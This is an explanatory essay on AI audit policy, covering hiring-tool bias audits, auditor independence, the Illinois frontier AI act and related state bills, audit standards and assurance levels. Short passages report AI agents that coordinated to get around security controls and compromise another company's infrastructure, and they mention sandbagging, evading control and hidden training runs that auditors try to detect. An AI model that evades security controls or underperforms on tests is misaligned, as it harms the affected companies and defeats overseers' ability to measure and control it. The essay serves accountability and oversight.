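# AI Audit Policy: Mandates, Liability, Access and the Roles of Regulators

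## What an AI audit is and why it needs law behind it

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a stated standard, ending in a reported finding. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, recognizes faces, places advertisements and estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Some auditors work for the company whose system they check, as employees or contractors. Others are academics, journalists or civil society groups that the company did not invite. Audit policy determines who must submit to an audit, who may carry one out, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad result. Without such rules, the company decides most of this itself.

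### The parts of an audit

The hiring-software company pymetrics is a useful example because two outside groups have studied its product in depth. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of people who already do that job, and the model marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers rarely consider applicants in the second group any further.

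*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of this tool from the summer of 2020 that shows all the parts of an audit. The *auditee*, the company or public body under examination, was pymetrics. The *auditor* was a team from Northeastern University. The *standard* was the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. To apply it, an auditor divides the share of one group's applicants that the tool recommends by the share for the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 is a warning sign of adverse impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking procedure puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

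The *evidence* was source code, internal manuals, one full client dataset and eight of the working files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. The *finding* was that the code did test models against the rule before release, and that the audit team could not get a biased model past those tests by feeding in manipulated data. The *consequence* was that pymetrics had 30 days under the contract to repair any fault before the team could discuss it in public, and it planned to send the report to its clients. A fuller finding would also assign work, like the sample in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which includes a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and a named owner for the repair.

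*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes the audit team as "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to important qualifications. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and they left out pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later examined records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is too high to count as adverse impact. But when each position was analyzed separately, 10.6% of those they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications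 from Black applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity within one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants seek a warehouse job, and the tool recommends 80 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white applicants. Another 100 of each seek a finance job, and it recommends 30 Black and 60 white applicants. When the jobs are pooled, the tool has recommended 110 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 1.0, even though it is 0.5 for the finance job.

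The two studies do not contradict each other, because the Northeastern team checked whether models passed a test before launch, using data from past players, while Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes after launch. An employer who heard only that the tool had "passed" would not have known which of these the auditors had checked. The later figures are also limited, because most applicants did not state their race and adverse impact does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the rule a crude test that both misses suspect practices and flags harmless ones.

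Calculating the ratio is an *evaluation*, a test of what a system does. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a standard and reports whether the system complies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an *impact assessment* as a more open-ended inquiry that an organization usually carries out on its own system, covering the trade-offs behind a deployment as well as its measured performance. An employer assessing a hiring tool might ask whether game scores should decide who gets an interview at all, or what happens to people whom the same vendor's models reject everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than chance would produce. An audit against the four-fifths rule alone would not cover this problem.

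### Who does the auditing

There are conventionally three types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. At pymetrics, for example, a data scientist completed a checklist of more than 100 questions for each model, and a colleague reviewed it before release. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when an employer tests a hiring tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor comes from outside the audited organization and has no stake in the result.

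Paid contractors are hard to place in this scheme. Raji and colleagues count an outside body hired specifically to conduct an audit as a third party. Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), call contractors second parties and keep "third party" for people with no contractual tie to the company. The Northeastern team could be classed either way, since pymetrics paid for its work through a grant to the university. Four pymetrics employees are also among the paper's eight authors. When the company marketed the result as a third-party audit, members of the research community objected in an open letter.

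For lawmakers, it is more useful to classify auditors by how they gained access. An *appointed auditor* works under a contract or a legal mandate, and the auditee grants access. An *independent researcher* studies a system without being engaged by its owner. Bommasani and colleagues count as independent researchers even though pymetrics supplied their data, because the agreement gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

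Appointed auditors and independent researchers need different help from the law. Appointed auditors already have access, but their client may narrow the scope, withhold the report or hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. Independent researchers may never get access. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and US anti-hacking law has long worried journalists who collect data from websites automatically. Even when a company cooperates, researchers depend on its goodwill, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that their own results may discourage other vendors from sharing data.

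### What the company controls

A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, while the vendor sees every score for every applicant and employer. Outsiders can send fictitious applications and count the replies, but they cannot tell whether an algorithm or a person turned an application down. The vendor therefore has most of the information and decides how much of it to share. HireVue, another hiring vendor, commissioned an audit in which the auditor reviewed documents about a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue then required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

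The company often picks and pays the auditor as well, and there is good evidence from older industries that this biases findings. The company can also ignore the auditor's report. Among the auditors who answered the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

Many companies choose not to look for bias in their AI systems. Several people interviewed for the same study said that company lawyers resist audits because a record of bias creates legal exposure, while ignorance offers some protection. This is probably the strongest argument for a mandate, because a voluntary system puts a company that investigates itself in a worse legal position than a competitor that does not.

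Voluntary audits cover only the vendors who agree to them, though Wilson and colleagues make a good case that a paid audit can be serious work. They kept their test methods secret from pymetrics, collected payment before delivering any findings and retained the right to publish unfavorable results. Raji and colleagues reply that pymetrics still helped to frame the questions, which compromised the auditors' independence. The later data give that objection some force, since checks on deployed models were among the matters left out of scope.

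### What older audit systems show

Other fields have used audits for a long time, and the main contribution of Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho is to ask what those fields have learned. They surveyed 13 audit programs, almost all American, in finance, health, the environment, transport and consumer products. The programs have little in common beyond being called audits.

| Program | Who audits | What starts an audit |
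|---|---|---|
| Financial audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Independent auditors whom the company hires | A yearly duty |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | Private bodies with state accreditation | A yearly duty |
| Children's toys | Accredited laboratories | A duty covering every toy for children of 12 or under |
| Nursing homes in Medicare and Medicaid | State agencies | A yearly duty, with extra visits after complaints or poor results |
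| Clinical trials | The Food and Drug Administration | Routine selection, or a complaint |
| Environmental self-audits | The company itself | The company's own choice, in return for lower penalties |

Raji and colleagues sort the differences under five headings: how the target and scope are set, how independent the auditor is, what access and protection the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what happens after the audit. Every program gives auditors a way to see confidential information, which undercuts the claim that trade secrets make AI a special case. Wherever the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, an official body must first accredit the auditor. Nearly every program also has a specific standard to audit against.

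From this they conclude that a legal requirement for "audits" settles very little. If the auditee chooses the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few duties afterwards, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company checking itself. They are answering people who hoped for more, such as the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested that audits modeled on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting might work better than regulation. They argue that ESG covers so much, under such loose standards, that a certificate can become an empty claim. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly concluded from the early hiring audits that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

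The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its comparison. The evidence is selective, it mixes government inspections with private audits, and it treats each design feature separately when the features may work only in combination. Access, for example, may be of little use if the auditor is not independent. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much any single reform would help.

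Deborah Raji had already sketched a remedy in a proposal that Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports. It has three parts:

- A national incident reporting system would collect complaints of harm and show auditors where to look first.
- An independent audit oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise the work.
- Regulators would arrange data access for certified auditors, and companies would have to provide it.

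Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could run much of this, since it already has investigative powers, an incident database and a process for vetting auditors. Other existing bodies could serve as models. The Food and Drug Administration collects reports of adverse drug events, and a public board has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The 2022 paper also proposes a register of audit results, public at least in summary, so that a company cannot simply shelve a bad report.

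Incident reporting looks like the weakest of the three for a hiring tool, because people complain about harms they can see and an applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of poorer neighborhoods complain less to city hotlines. A complaint system would also need a duty to notify applicants that an algorithm was used.

### What auditors reported in 2022

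*Who Audits the Auditors?*, published the same year, was the first broad survey of the people doing this work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 individuals at 189 organizations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and surveyed the wider group. They received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standardized framework and set of tools. Of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality as the reason for not sharing. Auditors said their two biggest barriers were cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited. About 65% had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time.

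Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, 42% for all AI systems and 53% only for high-stakes ones. Most (82%) also wanted mandatory disclosure of at least the key results. Accreditation of auditors was among their lowest priorities, which is in tension with Raji's oversight board. Critics feared that accreditation would become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

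These numbers describe a small, mostly American and European group, some of whose members stood to gain business from a mandate. They are also four years old. More recent evidence suggests that the basic weaknesses remain. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered lack an external, independent auditor and that about two-thirds are still concepts or proposals.

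### The order of the decisions

A legislature that wants audits of hiring tools, or of much more powerful systems, must make a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the rest. It must first write the mandate, which specifies which companies must be audited, how often, and against which legal duties. It must then set the standard and the depth of the examination, where even the choice between pooled and per-position figures can reverse the result. After that, it can decide who may audit, who pays them, and which models, records and staff they may reach. Independent researchers need a separate route to systems and data, and researchers, auditors and employees who speak up all need protection from lawsuits and retaliation.

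The next question is liability, both for developers whose systems do harm and for auditors who sign careless or false reports. Lawmakers must also decide who receives the findings, how quickly the company must correct faults and what it pays if it does not. Regulators, state testing bodies and private auditors have to divide the work. Finally, someone has to find out whether the regime changes anything. New York City's hiring law, in effect since 2023, already provides some evidence on this.

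## Writing the mandate: who is audited, how often and against which duties

An audit mandate is a legal duty to undergo an audit. Its drafters must decide what triggers that duty, and therefore which companies it covers, and how often audits take place. They must also decide whether the auditor will examine a model, a particular use of it or the whole company, and which legal duties the auditor will check compliance with. Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

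Illinois has the first US law requiring outside audits of large frontier developers, the largest of the companies that use the most computing power to train general-purpose models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

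### Choosing the trigger

Frontier AI laws usually use the amount of computation in training as their first criterion for coverage, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so know whether the law will apply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by splitting training into stages.

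The number of training operations is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models that its drafters wanted to cover. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a different objection when he vetoed a broader frontier bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict rules based on a model's size, with too little regard for whether the system was being used in high-risk settings.

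A revenue threshold exempts universities and small companies, and anyone can check it against the accounts. Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. But revenue reflects a developer's ability to pay for an audit and has little to do with danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would fall below the threshold.

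Two California bills of December 2026 would base developers' duties at least partly on their spending. The ASSURE Act's strictest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). SB 27 combines two tests, which *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives as more than $1 billion of such spending over twelve months and at least one model above 10²⁵ operations. A spending test covers investor-funded laboratories, but it gives companies a reason to classify research costs as something else.

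A drafter can also choose which systems to audit by their use. New York City's law covers hiring tools of any size, which works better for a product like pymetrics that no frontier threshold would cover. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of national rules, Vietnam sorts AI systems by risk and requires audits of the high-risk ones. Selecting by use suits general-purpose models less well, because they have too many uses to list and the developer does not control most of them. It also misses dangers that arise before anyone outside the company has used the model, such as the theft of its weights.

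A model's capability is the most direct trigger for an audit. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. But someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and a developer that runs those tests itself has some control over whether the law covers it. It seems more workable to base the duty to test on computing power or spending, and the depth of the audit on the test results.

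### Choosing the time

An audit before release can keep a dangerous model from reaching the public. Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. However, the auditor works under pressure, since each extra week delays a product. The findings can also go out of date. Some pymetrics models passed tests before launch but later showed adverse impact. Developers may also use a new model internally, for example in their own research, long before they release it. The ASSURE Act would therefore require a risk assessment before internal use as well as before release.

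Yearly audits are easier to plan and suit a company's procedures, which change slowly, but they suit individual models less well. Suppose a developer releases a model in February 2028, hires its auditor that autumn and publishes the audit report in February 2029. The public would learn of a fault a year after the release, when the company may already have replaced the model.

Auditing after an incident concentrates effort where something has gone wrong, but whether an audit happens depends on how the law defines an incident. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met California's threshold for reporting to the government. One was an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes hundreds of agents that coordinated, got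 around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure.

The Illinois definition might not cover such an event either. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

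Continuous checking avoids both the long wait and the problem of definition. SB 27 would make developers publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. Checks this frequent cost the most, and an auditor who works beside the same staff all year may become reluctant to criticize them.

A sensible mandate could combine a yearly audit of procedures with a shorter check after each major release or incident. Under the Illinois act, a developer describes in its own framework how it determines when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. If a mandate built on that act used the same test to trigger audits, the developer would control when those audits happened.

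### Choosing what to examine and which duties to test

A model is easiest to test and compare with others, but its behavior in use also depends on filters, surrounding software and users. An audit of a single use can examine more directly how a system affects people, but it must be repeated for every employer or hospital. An audit of the company can cover security, internal use and the decision to release, which a test of the model would not reveal. However, a company can follow a careful procedure and still release a dangerous model.

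The choice of duties matters at least as much. The lightest duty is to publish something, which an auditor can check almost mechanically. A duty to follow one's own safety plan requires the auditor to examine conduct, but not to judge the quality of the plan. A numerical rule, like the four-fifths rule in hiring, gives a clear answer but can be crude. No legislature has an equivalent number for catastrophic risk.

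The most demanding option is a duty about the outcome. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI favors such a duty because it gives the public recourse when a company fails to protect them. An auditor would have to decide how much risk is unreasonable, often on disputed evidence, and two competent auditors could well disagree. A drafter who wants consistent reports will be tempted to choose a lighter duty, as Illinois largely did.

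### The Illinois act, clause by clause

The act is organized around *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

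From January 1, 2028, Section 10 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, its documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Under Section 10, it must also issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, regularly send a state agency summaries of the risks from internal use, and be honest in public statements about catastrophic risk.

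From the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, the developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The clause sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. The first audits will examine frameworks that only recently became binding in Illinois, although developers that California already regulates will have had theirs for longer.

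The auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require confidentiality and that the auditor read documents on its premises. These restrictions are understandable precautions against the theft of model weights, but they also make it harder for an auditor to keep evidence for an unwelcome finding. Section 10 names nobody to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary.

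**The report.** The auditor must include:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that exist
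- the method and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantial compliance", so an auditor must decide whether, for example, two late updates and one skipped test still qualify. The requirement to describe material deviations helps, because readers can see the faults as well as the overall verdict.

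Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. By the same deadline, it must send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. Officials who ask for access also see the report "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

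This rule seems to be left over from an older design. The redaction clause matches, almost word for word, the California provision in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which governs documents that a company writes and publishes about itself. Illinois applied the clause to an outsider's report on the company, and allowed redactions even in the copies given to the officials who enforce the law. Another part of the Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those officials from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected them to hold some. A later amendment could settle the matter by requiring that officials receive the full text in confidence.

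Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer faces a penalty if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, and the act does not separately require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

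### What a clean report would leave untested

The Illinois act limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, while incident reporting is in Section 15 and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. An auditor could read the company's procedure for responding to incidents, because the framework must include one, but would have no mandate to check whether the company reported a real incident within the required 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations, and Cooley's summary is similar.

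The drafters may not have intended this gap. Section 17 lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. That is a broader audit than the Illinois act itself clearly requires.

A more serious gap is that Section 10 specifies the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to commit to on each. Suppose Company A promises to withhold any model that completes 90% of a set of weapons-related tasks, while Company B sets its limit at 30%. Company A's model scores 60%, Company B's scores 40%, and both companies release their models. Company A has followed its framework and can expect a clean report. Company B has broken its own rule, so its auditor must report a deviation and the Attorney General may seek a penalty, even though its model scored lower.

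A company that anticipates this has a reason to write a loose framework. Even an auditor who considered a 90% limit reckless would have little basis for objecting, because the act calls for recommendations on "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

Two provisions of Section 10 give the auditor somewhat more to check. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so ignoring a well-known standard would at least stand out. The developer also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare the developer's public assurances with its private test results. This comparison could be powerful, but the provision exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

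The act does not clearly require auditors to judge whether a model is safe or whether its safeguards work. Cooley suggests that AI audits involve such judgments and so go beyond familiar compliance exercises. A good audit would include them, and an ambitious auditor might attempt them as part of reviewing internal controls. A mandate that required them would direct the auditor to say whether the thresholds and safeguards are adequate, and would name a standard for deciding that.

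### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Illinois built on two laws that rely on developers' own reports, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto. He then convened a working group to develop a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates the law's enactment to September 29, 2025, and lists frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports among its requirements. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same core requirements.

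Neither law requires an audit. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a self-described policy commitment". A company must carry out any outside assessment it promises, but it has few obligations if it promises very little.

New York's law also shows why a drafter should check the current text of a statute before copying it. Levi and colleagues report that New York adds a test of $100 million in computing costs and sets its casualty threshold at 100 people, but Latham & Watkins describe definitions that match California's. New York amended the act after the legislature passed it, which may explain the difference. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which ARI had praised, does not appear in Latham & Watkins' comparison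 of the three laws.

There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and publish their reasoning, and government bodies can then verify the claims. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies' limits, such as one company's 90% and another's 30%.

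Disclosure produces good evidence only if companies report what matters. Bauer-Kahan's office says that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from voluntary reports. ARI argues that SB 53 cannot easily keep up with the technology. Legislators acknowledged in the act that it may become out of date, and their remedy is an annual report from an agency. ARI wants a federal law that lets agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures.

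### Evaluators inside the company

The ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would bring SB 53 much closer to supervision. Its sponsors include the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It is still only a bill, and the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

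The state would assign *embedded evaluators* to work within large frontier developers. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which Newsweek reports could suspend a model's training, use or release. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but expects its technical faults to be repaired, and adds that it would lower the model threshold to 10²⁵ operations. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

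| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | California ASSURE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Bill, introduced December 2026 |
| Model threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
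| Compulsory outside check | Yearly audit by a firm the company hires | None | None | Evaluators whom the state assigns |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |

An embedded evaluator could watch a release decision being made, while a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct it from documents months later. The company would also no longer choose its examiner. But each evaluator would be another person with access to valuable secrets, and the state would have to recruit people whom the developers themselves want to hire. Daily contact may also lead evaluators to adopt the company's view of what is normal, though rotating them could reduce this risk. If evaluators only run tests, the public still needs someone to compare the results with the act's duties and report whether the company met them.

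Congress could preempt state audit mandates. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it when the California bills appeared.

### Whether a mandate should wait for standards

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two laws that California enacted in September 2026 to designate and register AI auditors. Xinhua reports that the association said the state was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment the rules further. The timing objection applies more strongly to Illinois, which makes the audit itself compulsory. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase whose meaning is much less settled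 in AI than in finance. Few of the AI auditors surveyed in 2022 used a standardized framework. Without a standard, the easiest course is to audit only the paperwork, by confirming that the required framework exists, covers all ten matters and appeared on time.

Supporters of an early mandate can reply that standards develop through practice, and that few firms will train frontier auditors before the law gives them clients. The same survey provides some evidence for this, since auditors named companies' unwillingness as a main barrier. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors in Illinois, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. The state has allowed nearly 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits, and the firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. Levi and colleagues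 suggest a trial audit before the duty begins.

The reply is convincing about the number of auditors but less so about the quality of their work. A company that is required to buy an audit may not want a thorough one. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and that risk gives a company good reason to prefer a bland report. Demand from such companies could produce an industry skilled mainly at confirming that documents exist.

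On balance, it seems better to start early with a narrow audit, provided that someone has the power to raise the standard as experience accumulates. The Illinois act only partly provides for this. The state's emergency management agency must report on the act each year from January 1, 2029, and may recommend changes, but the act does not authorize it to write audit standards. Auditors also have no deadline, so the agency may have very few completed audits to draw on for its first report.

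## Setting the standard and depth of an audit

Once a law requires an audit, someone must decide what counts as a pass and how hard the auditor should look for faults. These are separate choices. Passing an exhaustive audit is strong evidence only that the company met the standard, which may be weak. A hurried audit may miss serious failures even when the standard is demanding.

### What an auditor can measure against

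An auditor can assess a company against a statute, the company's own safety framework, a technical standard or the auditor's own judgment of risk. The same company can pass one of these and fail another.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on 50 hacking tasks before release, and to withhold any model that solves 25 or more. The framework does not specify how many attempts the model gets, and staff allow one per task. The model has a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt, so it solves about 10 tasks and the developer releases it.

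An auditor would pass the company under a statute that requires only that developers publish a framework and follow it, and also under the framework itself. But a technical standard might require ten attempts at each task, because a real attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model would then solve about 45 of the 50 tasks, far above the company's own limit. An auditor relying on judgment could pass or fail the company, depending on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks and how well the company's filters block such requests.

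A *compliance audit* determines whether the company did what the statute or the framework requires. A *safety audit* determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A compliance audit can replace a safety audit only if those requirements are a good measure of the risk.

A statute binds every company equally, but its terms are often too general to test. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act treats explainability as a central principle but contains no specific rules or techniques for achieving it. A company's own framework can be more precise, but then the company sets the standard it is audited against. A technical standard lets outsiders compare companies, but standards bodies often take years to revise one, and AI capabilities can change within months. An auditor's judgment can catch a danger that nobody foresaw, but it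 varies from one auditor to another.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors both verify a company's claims about its safety and security and evaluate its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Experts would supply criteria for new risks that these sources cover poorly. They acknowledge that no generally accepted set of criteria is yet detailed enough for this work.

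The choice of standard also determines which harms an auditor considers. Brundage and colleagues sort risks into intentional misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behavior partly, and the social harms not at all. An auditor working only from those laws would have no reason to check whether a chatbot encourages its users to harm themselves.

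Many readers of a clean report will not know about such exclusions. Finance has a similar "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require every report to list what the auditor left out and why, and to state the level of assurance behind its conclusions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

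An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
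|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, some internal documents and a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, decision records and staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Faults outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
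| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, including its chips and buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

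At **AAL-1**, the auditor runs private tests on a system and tries to provoke harmful behavior, but largely accepts the company's account of everything else. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. They concede that such limited work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

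**AAL-2.** The auditor bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence. This work includes rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, comparing written policy with records of actual decisions, and confirming that the model under test is the one customers use. The auditor also checks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In the hacking example, an AAL-1 auditor with a good private test might discover that the model succeeds when it can retry. An AAL-2 auditor might also discover that staff had first tested the model with ten attempts and reported only the lower score.

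At **AAL-3**, the auditor tries to establish that the company has not left out anything important. One method is *compute accounting*, which compares the computing power a company has with the uses it has recorded. If the records account for only 80% of the total, the rest may have gone into an undisclosed training run. Several accredited auditors would work over a number of years, paid by a source other than the company, and a certificate would lapse automatically after a material change.

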